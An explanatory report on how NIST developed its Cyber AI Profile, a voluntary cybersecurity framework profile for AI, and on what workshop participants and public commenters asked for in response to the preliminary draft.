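# How NIST developed the Cyber AI Profile and what public commenters said about it

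## What is the Cyber AI Profile, and who is writing it?

The Cyber AI Profile is a set of voluntary US guidelines on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and holding off attackers who use AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, is writing it as an addition to its Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security goals that many organisations already use. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. NIST took public comments on it until 30 January 2026.

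On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). NIST's web page for the project is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), so the subject of the work has not changed.

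### NIST and MITRE

NIST is developing the profile at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which brings together industry, academia and government to produce practical security guidance. Nine people wrote the preliminary draft. Katerina Megas and Barbara Cuthill belong to NIST's Applied Cybersecurity Division; Cuthill is also deputy manager of NIST's programme on cybersecurity for the Internet of Things, according to ExecutiveGov. The other seven come from MITRE, a not-for-profit organisation: Marissa Dotter, Michael Garris (who had left by the time the draft appeared), Ishika Khemani, Bronwyn Patrick, Noah Schiro, Julie Nethery Snyder and Mohammad Zarei.

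Most of the authors come from outside NIST, which reflects how the agency staffs the NCCoE. The centre draws on a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a research body that a private organisation runs under contract for the government. MITRE has run this one since 2014. NIST's first three tasks for it were worth about $29 million, and MITRE (2024) announced a renewal of the contract through 2029. NIST still leads the work, with one of its principal investigators overseeing each project and managing the team, including MITRE's specialists, according to the NCCoE's *About the Center*.

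### What the Profile adds to the Cybersecurity Framework

Version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0) lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, without prescribing how. It groups them under six Functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The Functions are divided into 22 Categories, and the Categories into 106 Subcategories, which are the most specific outcomes. Each Subcategory's code shows its Function and Category. For example, PR.DS-01 belongs to the Function Protect (PR) and the Category Data Security (PR.DS). It covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data, which means that nobody reads the data without permission or tampers with it, and that the people who need it can get it.

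A Community Profile sets priorities among the CSF's 106 outcomes, which the CSF itself does not rank. Each profile is for organisations that have something in common, such as a sector, a technology or a threat. NIST has made others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. In the Cyber AI Profile the common factor is AI, so it covers almost all organisations. A company can draw on it when writing its own Current Profile, which describes the outcomes it achieves today, and its Target Profile, which describes the ones it wants. The gaps between the two help it decide where to spend money and staff time.

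NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in 2023, is easy to confuse with the Profile. The AI RMF deals with the responsible use of AI in general and refers readers to the CSF and other tools for security, while the Profile covers only security. For example, the AI RMF applies when a hiring model turns down good candidates because of their sex, and the Profile applies when an intruder alters the records from which the model learns. Megas and colleagues note that the AI RMF is under revision and that a future version of the Profile will include it.

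A related NIST project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), is more detailed than the Profile. It adapts the security controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of concrete measures such as access rules and backups, to particular uses of AI, such as generative models and agents.

### Secure, Defend and Thwart

Megas and colleagues do not define AI in the draft. They use "AI systems" for anything with AI capabilities, from large language models to search engines and expert systems, to keep the document useful as the field changes. They divide the security problem into three Focus Areas.

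Secure covers the AI that an organisation runs, including the data, suppliers and infrastructure behind it. One of the draft's examples is a power grid that uses AI to balance loads. Its operator faces new risks as well as the usual threat of intruders, because AI systems are harder to predict than other software, and some of their weaknesses are in the model or its training data, which are hard to fix with a patch.

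Defend covers the use of AI as a tool for security teams. These teams face a large number of alerts, and AI can separate real threats from false alarms, pick out the most serious and suggest what to do during an attack. The Focus Area also covers the risks of relying on these tools, such as an analyst acting on something the model made up.

Thwart concerns attackers who use AI. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial generative AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. The attack didn't depend on the victims using AI, so Thwart matters even to organisations that don't use it. The security gaps were also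 familiar, which helps explain why so much of the draft's advice on Thwart is to continue ordinary security work, but sooner and more thoroughly.

The Focus Areas overlap. An AI tool that monitors a network for intruders comes under Defend because it helps protect the network, and under Secure because the tool itself needs protection.

### How to read the draft's tables

Most of the draft consists of six tables, one for each Function, with a row for each Subcategory. The column after the CSF's wording gives general considerations, which are notes on AI that apply to more than one Focus Area, and each Focus Area then has its own column.

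Each of those columns contains a proposed priority, sample considerations and example Informative References, which are pointers to standards, guidelines and research that may help with the outcome. The Defend column can also contain sample opportunities, which are ways AI could help achieve the outcome. In the row on log records (PR.PS-04), for example, the opportunity is to have AI scan the logs for unusual events, and the considerations are to have a person confirm the findings and to protect the logs from tampering.

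The priorities run from 1 to 3. A 1 (High) marks the Subcategories most critical to a Focus Area, which an organisation should typically address first, and a 2 (Moderate) marks the next in line. A 3 (Foundational) means generally important but less urgent, and Megas and colleagues insist that it does not mean low. They also call the ranking "a subjective exercise", which rests on observations in the field and expert judgement. The numbers have nothing to do with how hard an outcome is to achieve, and any organisation may change them to suit its own circumstances. (NIST has since proposed to drop the priorities.)

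For example, one row is for PR.DS-01, the Subcategory on stored data. Another is for ID.RA-08, which covers vulnerability disclosures. Under it, an organisation needs a process for receiving, analysing and responding to reports of flaws in its systems.

| | PR.DS-01: stored data | ID.RA-08: vulnerability disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| General considerations | Many AI systems depend on data, which attackers can poison or leak; the countermeasures are the same as for other software | None |
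| Secure | Priority 1. Standard cybersecurity practices apply; for the rationale, see the general considerations | Priority 3. Standard cybersecurity practices apply |
| Defend | Priority 1. Accurate, fast defence at scale requires trusted data | Priority 3. Standard cybersecurity practices apply |
| Thwart | Priority 2. Standard cybersecurity practices apply; for the rationale, see the general considerations | Priority 1. Standard cybersecurity practices apply; AI-enabled attacks can exploit vulnerabilities quickly and at scale |

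The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" appears in five of these six cells and throughout the tables. Megas and colleagues use it where they found no considerations unique to the Focus Area and think an organisation's existing security programme is enough. A cell can combine the phrase with a 1, because the number shows how urgent the work is rather than how to do it. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning that there is nothing to do.

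PR.DS-01 is an example. Its general considerations describe how bad data can ruin an AI system. For instance, an attacker who poisons the training data can spoil what the model learns. But according to the same paragraph, the remedies, including encryption and backups, are the ones organisations use for other software. The Secure column therefore assigns PR.DS-01 top priority but lists standard practices. The Defend column gives its own reason, that defensive tools need trustworthy data, and lists no opportunity for AI to help.

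The 2 under Thwart is harder to explain. The Secure and Thwart columns both refer to the general considerations for their rationale, but those do not explain why stored data should rank higher in one column than in the other. The neighbouring row on data in transit (PR.DS-02) lists the same threats of poisoning and leakage, yet it has a 3 in all three Focus Areas.

ID.RA-08 is more persuasive. An organisation's process for handling reports of flaws need not change because of AI, so the phrase appears in every column. But if attackers with AI can find and exploit a flaw faster, the organisation has less time to respond, and a report that sits unread for weeks becomes more dangerous. Megas and colleagues give this as their reason for the 1 under Thwart. An organisation that cares only about protecting its own models could leave this Subcategory until later.

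The reference lists are uneven too. For PR.DS-01, the general column lists 14 controls from SP 800-53, and the Secure column adds material from the software company Databricks, the security non-profit OWASP, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and MITRE's own catalogue of attacks on AI systems (ATLAS). Many cells under Thwart contain only a note that AI-specific references are pending. Some rationales are also missing. Under the draft's rules, a priority of 1 or 2 should come with a rationale, but the row on understanding stakeholders' expectations (GV.OC-02) has a 2 under Thwart with only the standard phrase.

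### The stages of the document, and its legal weight

Gaps like these are to be expected at this stage, because NIST is developing the Profile through several public versions. The first, a concept paper, set out the idea in February 2025, ahead of a workshop that April. NIST is using the preliminary draft to test the direction and content, and the document is openly unfinished (its glossary is a single sentence about what the glossary will contain). NIST will then take account of the comments in a fuller version, the initial public draft, and seek comments on that before publishing the final text.

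NIST has described this sequence inconsistently. In the web notice for the draft by Megas and colleagues, it invited feedback on "the next and final version", but in the draft itself and in NIST's news release, the next step is an initial public draft. NIST planned to release the initial public draft in 2026, but in mid-November it still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". More than one public draft is also possible. NIST released the Community Profile for semiconductor manufacturing as an initial public draft in February 2025, and NIST (2026) announced a second public draft on 2 December 2026.

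Even the final Profile will be voluntary, like the CSF. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, nevertheless presents it as a potential "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The firm reasons that laws and contracts often require "reasonable" security without defining it, and a detailed federal document gives regulators and plaintiffs something to measure a company against. Congress has also told the Pentagon to create a security assessment framework for the AI it buys. The firm thinks the Pentagon will probably consider the Profile, because it has often made NIST's cybersecurity standards compulsory for those it deals with.

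This forecast comes from a firm that advises on such matters, and the firm names no regulator or court that has used the draft in this way. A company faulted for ignoring a priority of 1 could also cite the draft in its defence, since Megas and colleagues let each organisation set its own priorities. Still, the concern extends beyond AI. After receiving feedback on its semiconductor profile, NIST stated the profile's "voluntary and non-regulatory nature" more clearly.

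## How did NIST get from a concept paper to a draft in 2025?

NIST spent most of 2025 asking people outside the agency what the Profile should contain. It published a concept paper in February, held a workshop in April and ran three online working sessions in August and September, then released the preliminary draft in December. The basic plan barely changed. The draft starts from CSF 2.0 and covers three subjects, as NIST proposed in February. The consultation had more effect on the details and also led to a separate project on security controls.

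### The concept paper

NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI Workshop Concept Paper* (2025) came out on 14 February, with comments due by 14 March. NIST began with four observations from its dealings with the cybersecurity field. People had no consistent vocabulary for how AI should affect an organisation's security strategy. Security staff had to plan for AI while keeping existing operations going. They would benefit from neutral guidance on what to do first. NIST also thought that advances in AI "do not necessarily require fundamental changes" in how organisations handle security, because existing standards still work if adapted. Many cells in the later draft reflect this last point and read "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

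NIST asked readers whether it should amend its cybersecurity guidance, its AI guidance or both, and whether it had picked the right three subjects. It also asked whether to include failures of AI design and implementation, which can do damage without an attacker, and whether to extend the work to privacy.

Three NIST frameworks bear on the subject: the CSF, the AI RMF and the Privacy Framework, which helps organisations manage privacy risks. NIST sketched four ways to combine them:

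- One profile built on the CSF, with mappings to the other two frameworks. This was NIST's initial proposal.
- Three profiles, each built on a different framework and pointing to the relevant parts of the other two. A privacy officer could then start from the Privacy Framework.
- One profile built on the CSF, with a list of shared concepts from the other frameworks beside each Subcategory. NIST expected this to work better as a reference than as an explanation.
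- One combined profile for a single activity that all three frameworks cover. NIST was already exploring this for data governance.

The draft is closest to the first option, but it lacks the mappings from the CSF's Subcategories to the Privacy Framework and the AI RMF. The only mapping throughout the tables is to the controls in SP 800-53, and Megas and colleagues copied it from an existing NIST list.

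### What the first commenters wanted

NIST summarised the comments on a slide at the April workshop. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2025), there was "broad support" for the three subjects and for starting with CSF 2.0. Commenters also wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks ("Don't re-invent wheel"). Friedman (2025) reported in *NIST launches work to develop artificial intelligence profile of cybersecurity framework* that Katerina Megas presented this as one of the main takeaways. Some commenters wanted NIST to integrate the AI RMF, and some were interested in similar guidance based on SP 800-53.

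Commenters called data both "the Crown Jewel" and the weakest link, and expected the AI supply chain to be the next big battleground. They also raised concerns about agentic AI (systems that take actions through tools with limited human direction), human oversight and data centres. They asked for practical help using the Profile, such as training and tools.

The slide doesn't include the number of comments or the commenters' names, so it is hard to know how broad the support was. People who answer a call from NIST's cybersecurity staff are also likely to support the CSF, since many of them already use it.

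### The workshop of 3 April

About half of the workshop was open to anyone online. After a short discussion of the CSF and the AI RMF, a panel on protecting AI systems had speakers from stackArmor, Protect AI, Databricks and Google. The panel on attack and defence had speakers from CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, OpenPolicy and Trend Micro. Most of these companies sell AI or security products. Neither panel included a hospital, a bank or any other organisation that mainly buys such products, although the Profile is also meant for them.

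In the afternoon, those who had come to the NCCoE in Rockville, Maryland, split into three groups and rotated through three breakout sessions of 55 minutes each. NIST described these tracks on the event page:

- Track A went over the descriptions of the three subjects and asked whether any were missing.
- Track B dealt with how organisations would use the Profile and what it should contain, such as priorities and references.
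- Track C considered which parts of the CSF matter most for AI.

MITRE staff ran the breakouts under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or where that person works. This makes it easier for people to talk about their employers' weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell whether a request came from a company with a product to sell.

Almost four months later, two people from MITRE who also co-wrote the later draft published a first account, NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop*. Participants thought that organisations should manage AI risk together with their other risks, and that lawyers, buyers and engineers need to work together on it. They wanted measurable benchmarks for defensive AI tools, which can raise false alarms and miss attacks, and clear documentation of where data comes from and how models behave. More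 specific suggestions included cryptographic signatures for models, access rules for AI agents and incident plans for restoring an earlier version of a poisoned model.

Some of this went directly into the draft. At least four rows under Govern cite the blog post as an Informative Reference. The row on understanding stakeholders (GV.OC-02) repeats the post's sentence about legal, technical, purchasing and governance teams almost word for word. The row on suppliers' roles (GV.SC-02) repeats its line on the AI software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in an AI system. The repetition is good evidence that the workshop affected the text, but it is less useful to readers, because someone who follows the reference to learn how to make such an inventory will find the same sentence again.

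Participants called for a separate Focus Area on sensitive data, including privacy, but NIST kept the original three and pointed to its work on data governance. The draft treats data partly as a supply chain matter. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware (GV.SC-01).

The blog post was meant to serve readers until a full summary appeared. NIST published that summary, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (IR 8578), by Megas, Snyder and Patrick (2026), on 3 August 2026. This was sixteen months after the workshop and six months after the comment period on the preliminary draft had closed, so people who commented on the draft had only the blog post, the slides and a recording.

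### Where COSAiS came from

According to NIST, the requests for guidance based on SP 800-53 led to COSAiS. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an email to people following the Profile, the agency announced a subgroup to work on these control overlays and gave feedback at the workshop as the reason.

The timing fits, because NIST's list of its AI security work at the April workshop included no overlays, while the list it showed on 26 August had overlays for agents, large language models, prediction and classification. However, written comments on the concept paper had already raised the idea before the workshop. The consultation thus produced a second set of guidelines as well as the Profile, and organisations that want to know which controls to put in place will need both.

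### The heatmap

In Track C, participants discussed a "heatmap", a table with a score from 0 to 1 for each of the CSF's 22 Categories. The scores were meant to show how strongly existing advice on AI security emphasises each Category. The project team made it in three steps:

1. They collected publications on AI security. They used four organisations' work as "concept documents": the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Institute for Security and Technology, and R Street. For the mapping itself they used material from Databricks, Google, OWASP, the EU's cybersecurity agency and MITRE's ATLAS.
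2. They checked whether CSF 2.0 addresses the threats and countermeasures in these publications.
3. They matched the countermeasures to CSF Subcategories and assessed the coverage. Advice to encrypt stored training data, for example, would belong under PR.DS-01, and so under Data Security.

Data Security was at 1.0, followed by Asset Management at 0.7 and Platform Security at 0.6. Supply chain risk and access control were both at 0.5. The six Categories under Respond and Recover were each at 0.0 or 0.1.

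NIST's slides give no formula for the scores, but they appear to be based on counts. In a later version with two decimal places, every score is a multiple of 1/24, as it would be if someone had counted the matches in each Category and divided by the highest count. If so, a score shows how often the publications mention a Category relative to the one they mention most. The low scores for Respond and Recover could then mean that the publications contain little advice on incidents, which would be a reason for the Profile to include more. Participants at the same workshop asked for incident plans designed for attacks on AI.

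The sources were also few and closely tied to the project. Databricks and Google had speakers on the morning panel, and ATLAS belongs to MITRE. NIST warned that the heatmap was a discussion tool and "not intended to be used for any other purpose".

### The summer working sessions

NIST planned three online sessions for the community of interest (COI), an open group of volunteers it consults on the Profile. NIST's *New Blog and Pre-Recorded Session Now Available!* (2025) listed Secure for 5 August, Defend for 19 August and Thwart for 2 September, each lasting three hours with up to 500 participants. Friedman's *NIST cancels first virtual working session on next steps* (2025) reported that NIST cancelled the Secure session after attendees had trouble signing on to Zoom. NIST moved it to 26 August, so Defend came first.

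Participants went through the CSF one Function at a time and answered anonymous polls. NIST asked them which Categories the heatmap over- or under-emphasised, which countermeasures were most critical and where they needed more guidance. At the Thwart session, NIST also polled participants on which Functions AI-enabled attacks would affect most, and the results helped set the order of discussion. The slides start with Detect and end with Recover, which suggests that participants expected these attacks to affect detection most and recovery least. Concern about attackers using AI had already come up at the first two sessions, according to Washington Technology's *Is artificial intelligence a friend, foe or frenemy?* (2025).

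By then NIST had replaced the single heatmap with separate ones for the Focus Areas. In the slides on Secure (NIST, *Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions*, 2025), supply chain risk had risen to 1.0 and Risk Assessment to 0.92, while Data Security had fallen to 0.37. In the slides on Thwart (NIST, *Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions*, 2025), Risk Assessment was at 1.00 and Data Security at 0.96. It is odd that Data Security fell under Secure, since that Focus Area covers the data behind AI systems and commenters had called data the crown jewel. NIST named the same nine sources as in April, but the team may now have counted advice about training data as advice about the supply chain, as the draft does with much of it.

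The sessions also show how the draft's layout developed. NIST's example format in August had one column for each Focus Area and a single column of references at the end. As a model, NIST showed its profile for electric vehicle fast charging, which has a column of points that apply to the whole industry and cells that read "Applicable, no additional" considerations. The draft's general considerations closely match that column, and its stock phrase about standard practices closely matches those cells. The draft also has priority numbers, which the August format did not.

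When the draft came out, NIST wrote that more than 6,500 individuals had joined the COI "to contribute" to the Profile. SiliconANGLE (2025) called them "more than 6,500 contributors", which claims too much, because people join by filling in a form on NIST's project page and don't have to do anything after that. The three sessions had room for 1,500 people at most, less than a quarter of the membership. Some people also took part more than once, such as the employee of the security company Zenity who wrote its *Why Detection?* after attending the workshop and the session on Secure. Members could also email comments, but the 6,500 figure measures interest in the Profile and is little use for estimating how many people helped to write it.

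### From the heatmap to the priorities

In May 2026, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) said the summer sessions had "refined cybersecurity priorities for each Focus Area". One way to test this claim is to compare the heatmaps with the priorities in the draft, where 1 is the most urgent and 3 the least. The Govern Function has six Categories and 31 Subcategories. The table gives each Category's heatmap scores and the number of its Subcategories with a priority of 1 or 2 in the draft.

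| Category under Govern | April score | Secure: August score | Secure: 1 or 2 in the draft | Thwart: September score | Thwart: 1 or 2 in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7 of 10 | 0.46 | 2 of 10 |
| Organizational context | 0.3 | 0.40 | 2 of 5 | 0.29 | 1 of 5 |
| Risk management strategy | 0.1 | 0.56 | 3 of 7 | 0.04 | 3 of 7 |
| Roles and responsibilities | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2 of 4 | 0.21 | 4 of 4 |
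| Policy | 0.1 | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.00 | 1 of 2 |
| Oversight | 0.1 | 0.27 | 1 of 3 | 0.00 | 2 of 3 |

Under Secure, the two match on the supply chain, which has both the highest score and the largest share of urgent Subcategories. The other Categories show little pattern. Roles and responsibilities had almost no weight in the heatmap, yet half of its Subcategories have a 1 or a 2. Under Thwart, the order is nearly reversed. Supply chain risk had the highest score of the six, but eight of its ten Subcategories have a 3. Oversight had a score of zero, but two of its three Subcategories have a 2. Some of these Categories are so small that changing one number would visibly affect the comparison, but the mismatch under Thwart is too large for that to explain it.

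The row on stored data (PR.DS-01) doesn't follow the scores either. It has a 1 under Secure, where Data Security scored 0.37, and only a 2 under Thwart, where Data Security scored 0.96. Risk Assessment scored very high in both heatmaps, so the row on vulnerability disclosures (ID.RA-08) follows the scores under Thwart, where it has a 1, but not under Secure, where it has a 3.

NIST had warned against using the heatmap for anything but discussion, and it seems to have followed its own advice. Megas and colleagues do not mention the heatmaps when they explain the priorities. Participants may have persuaded them to drop some of the scores, but the poll questions were about whole Categories, while the draft ranks individual Subcategories. There are also sensible reasons for some of the differences. For example, including cybersecurity in human resources practices (GV.RR-04) has a 1 under Thwart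 because attackers with AI may change their methods faster, so security teams need more staff and training to keep up. A count of the countermeasures in technical guides would probably not reflect that.

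## Who commented on the preliminary draft, and what did they ask for?

Most of the commenters and workshop participants whose views are public supported the draft and asked NIST to add to it. The most common request was for more on AI agents. Many also wanted help putting the Profile into practice, but some warned that detailed guidelines would soon be out of date.

### The call for comments

Megas and colleagues opened the draft for comment on 16 December 2025 and set a deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 30 January 2026. This gave people 45 days, including the Christmas and New Year holidays. They welcomed remarks on anything in the draft, but had questions on four subjects:

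- **Use and topics.** How would readers use the document, how would it change what they do, and does it cover enough to help them set priorities?
- **Focus Areas.** Do the descriptions of Secure, Defend and Thwart match the way organisations use AI?
- **Tables.** Should the three Focus Areas stay side by side or appear separately? Would a spreadsheet help? How do the priorities compare with existing practice, and which references should NIST add?
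- **Glossary.** Which terms need a definition?

Commenters could fill in a template from the project page or send an email. Megas and colleagues warned that all comments were "subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act", which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. This warning did not commit NIST to publishing the comments. As of mid-November 2026, NIST had thanked commenters on its project page but had not posted their submissions there. Outsiders therefore depend mainly on NIST's summaries and on what commenters chose to make public.

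### What the figure of 1,400 comments means

In a 2026 blog post, *Reflections from the Second NIST Cyber AI Profile Workshop*, NIST wrote that it was reviewing "the 1,400+ comments received during the workshop and the public comment period". The figure includes remarks made at the workshop, and NIST did not give a separate number for written comments. Two later NIST papers, both titled *Discussion Essay* (2026) and written for working sessions on 28 April and 12 May, describe the 1,400+ comments only as "received on the draft".

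The figure also doesn't show how many people commented, because one person can make many comments. An email from the consultant Gideon Rasmussen contains four general requests and 27 suggested entries for the tables. If NIST counted each of these separately, Rasmussen made 31 comments, and about 45 such emails would account for the total. If most people made only one comment, there were far more than 45 commenters.

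According to NIST workshop slides, more than 70 experts from industry and academia gave feedback on NIST's separate draft guidelines about the misuse of AI models.

### Whose submissions are public

At least five submissions are public in full, in summary or through press coverage:

- **The Cybersecurity Coalition**, an industry group. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs it, published a summary of its comments.
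- **The Hacking Policy Council**, which the same centre runs. It works on the reporting of security flaws and on legal protection for the people who look for them.
- **The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI)**, a trade association for technology companies. Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks in CSF 2.0 draft* (2026) quotes its comments of 30 January at length.
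- **BSA**, a trade association for business software companies. On the web page for its filing of 29 January, BSA (2026) agrees that guidance based on the CSF would be valuable, but lists no specific requests.
- **Gideon Rasmussen**, who commented in a personal capacity. Rasmussen (2026), in *Feedback*, published the full email, dated 4 January.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and BSA both refer to the "initial public draft", but they must mean the preliminary draft. BSA's filing dates from the comment period, when no initial public draft existed. The Center's summary is undated, but it describes as ongoing a NIST request for information on the security of AI agents that ran from 8 January to 9 March 2026. The mistake is easy to make because the draft's cover reads "Initial Preliminary Draft".

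Four of the five commenters are industry or policy groups, and the fifth is a consultant. None is a bank, a hospital, a civil society group or a public agency, so these submissions are poor evidence of what such organisations want.

### Fewer entries and clearer roles

Rasmussen mainly complained that the draft is too long to use easily. He counted 428 entries, based on four columns of guidance for each of 107 Subcategories, but the CSF has 106 Subcategories, so the correct figure is 424. He also found 151 uses of the phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", enough for more than a third of the entries.

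Rasmussen asked NIST to merge the four columns into one and combine it with the examples that already accompany the CSF. In his illustration, the row on configuration management keeps three existing examples and gains one about setting up AI software so that its supplier can't train commercial models on company data. A company that adopts the Profile has to fit it into its own list of security controls, which Rasmussen argues must stay as short as possible. He thinks 27 entries on AI would be enough, though he calls this one person's opinion.

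However, the list is short partly because all 27 entries concern AI that an organisation builds, buys or uses. None suggests using AI for defence or preparing for attackers who use it. The row on vulnerability disclosures (ID.RA-08) would have no AI guidance, although the draft gives it top priority under Thwart.

Rasmussen also wanted NIST to label each entry for "AI Consumer" or "AI Developer", because some companies only buy AI and can't apply advice on building it. ITI similarly asked NIST to distinguish more clearly between developers and deployers. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model can control who uses it, but usually can't inspect the training data. The request for labels seems easier to meet than the one for a single column, since NIST wouldn't have to remove anything.

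### How the frameworks fit together

ITI's members called the Profile a useful bridge between ordinary cybersecurity and AI, but found it hard to apply several overlapping frameworks at once. The association asked for guidance on setting up one governance structure that satisfies them all. It also suggested closer links to NIST's guidance on secure software development and generative AI.

The Cybersecurity Coalition made much the same point. It noted that the draft refers to the AI RMF, SP 800-53 and the Privacy Framework, and asked NIST to explain how they work together. Both groups were asking for something close to the mappings NIST had proposed in February 2025. A company that has to report separately on security, privacy and AI risk could use such mappings to avoid doing the same work three times.

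The Coalition also wanted more on governance in the main text, as well as in the table for the Govern Function, because AI changes fast, can behave unpredictably and is becoming part of more systems. It asked NIST to emphasise monitoring after deployment, since updates and retraining can introduce new risks. For instance, a model might pass every check at launch and then learn from poisoned data a month later.

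### AI agents

The Coalition, ITI and Rasmussen all wanted more on agentic AI. Eight of Rasmussen's 27 entries are about agents, including requests to limit the data and tools agents can access and to log their inputs, outputs and actions.

The Coalition focused on identity and asked NIST to cover how to tell human and AI identities apart. Security systems normally check who is asking for access and what that person may do, but an AI agent may act unsupervised, either for a person or on another agent's instructions. If an employee's agent asks a second agent to pay an invoice, the company needs to know afterwards which of them acted and who authorised it. The Coalition argued that the draft doesn't address these needs.

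ITI proposed tracking this kind of delegation, watching for sudden changes in an agent's behaviour, and protecting the sensitive data that agents exchange. It also wanted Secure to cover the software around a model, such as components that retrieve documents, enforce safety rules, direct requests and store an agent's memory. An attacker can change an AI system's answers by altering stored documents, without touching the model, so a company that lists only its models will miss part of what it has to protect.

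Both groups knew that NIST was already working on agents elsewhere. The Coalition asked for the Profile to complement that work, and ITI wanted NIST to recognise that agents were becoming a common part of AI systems. Their case for including agents in the Profile is strong, because agents can affect almost every part of a security programme and an organisation that starts from the CSF might never look at a separate document about them.

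### Bias, hallucinations and the reporting of flaws

The Hacking Policy Council asked NIST to separate cybersecurity risks from wider concerns about trustworthiness, such as bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It argued that organisations find, confirm, fix and disclose these problems in different ways. Suppose one outside researcher tricks a chatbot into revealing customer records, and another finds that it gives worse answers in Spanish than in English. The security team can reproduce the leak and close it, but the language problem may need many test questions and a different team.

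Rasmussen's entries don't follow this division. He recommends testing algorithms for bias, training staff about hallucinations and requiring suppliers to explain how they detect bias. The Council's approach fits a cybersecurity framework better, since the AI RMF already covers bias. Hallucinations are harder to exclude. A chatbot's false statement may have nothing to do with security, but if a defensive tool reports an attack that didn't happen, the security team may shut down a working system.

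The Council also supported vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell outsiders how to report a flaw, but noted that organisations may need different processes for different AI problems. The draft recommends standard practices for ID.RA-08 in all three Focus Areas. These positions are compatible if ID.RA-08 covers only security flaws, but the draft does not make that limit clear.

The Council's other requests were about outside testing. It wanted NIST to keep recognising AI red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and to stress legal and other protections for researchers who do authorised testing in good faith. It also supported extending bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) to problems specific to AI. Many of its members test AI systems and could gain business from such advice, though the advice could also help organisations learn of flaws before attackers exploit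 them.

### The workshop of 14 January 2026

NIST held its second workshop with 16 days of the comment period left. According to NIST's agenda, *Cyber AI Profile Workshop #2*, people could attend the morning talks in person or online, but the afternoon discussions were in person only. The discussions had one track for each of the three Focus Areas and a fourth for COSAiS, the related project on security controls. Each participant had time for three of the four tracks, so anyone who chose COSAiS missed the discussion of one Focus Area. NIST prohibited recording in these sessions.

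The slides for the afternoon include themes from the written comments that had arrived so far:

| Focus Area | Themes from the early comments |
|---|---|
| Secure | Auditable tracking and testing of AI; systems with several agents; new risks when AI uses tools |
| Defend | Protection and use of metadata; faster responses with AI; how AI tools relate to traditional ones |
| Thwart | Deepfakes and other synthetic media; response to rapid exploitation of flaws; continuous improvement and governance that is ready for an audit |

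These themes are useful because NIST had not posted the submissions behind them on the project page. Agents were already a concern four weeks after the draft came out, and some commenters wanted the CSF Subcategories themselves to address deepfakes. NIST didn't say how many comments raised each theme.

Workshop participants also said that agents might need special treatment in all three Focus Areas, and asked for more examples of them. NIST reported several other concerns in its blog post.

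Organisations were trying out multidisciplinary committees and new posts such as chief AI officer, but participants did not settle who is accountable when AI affects security.

Participants thought it remained critical to have a person involved when AI does security work. But ITI said that when a company runs its own models alongside those of several suppliers, checking them all by hand is "a significant challenge, if not impossible". It wanted NIST to recognise a need for continuous checks across systems, partly using AI. Both views can be accommodated if people approve the most serious actions and automated checks cover the rest, but NIST would then have to advise on which actions are serious enough to need approval.

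**Testing.** Participants found AI systems hard to test and manage, and discussed performance measures, benchmarks and certification as possible help.

As in April 2025, participants suggested AI bills of materials and cryptographic signatures for the supply chain. A signature can show whether anyone has altered a model since its supplier signed it.

**Shared terms.** NIST reported that participants thought the Profile was "on track" to provide a consistent set of AI terms for all industries. That seems too favorable, since the draft doesn't define AI and its glossary is empty.

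Participants wanted a workbook they could filter, more hyperlinks and a machine-readable version of the Profile. A company could load the machine-readable version into its compliance software instead of copying hundreds of entries by hand. Filtering would partly address Rasmussen's complaint, since readers could hide the columns and rows that don't apply to them.

Megas and colleagues wrote IR 8607, the full report on the workshop. NIST's record of it is dated 3 August 2026, the same day NIST published its report on the first workshop. NIST had already held three more working sessions on the Profile in April and May.

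### Detail and durability

Workshop participants asked NIST for use cases and examples, such as securing operational technology, which controls physical equipment. They also wanted resources for implementation, especially for smaller organisations and those struggling to adopt AI while keeping up their normal security work. But they asked NIST to avoid overly specific guidelines, which rapid changes in technology would make obsolete. The abstract of IR 8607 mentions both the stability of the Profile over time and ideas for specific guidance. NIST hasn't said how many participants held each view, or whether the same people held both.

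In the workshop tracks on Secure, Defend and Thwart, NIST asked, "Where is more specificity / detail needed?" It did not ask where the draft was too specific, although it did ask the COSAiS group whether any part of the control overlays was too abstract or too detailed. Participants who warned against too much detail did so without being asked, which suggests that they felt strongly about it.

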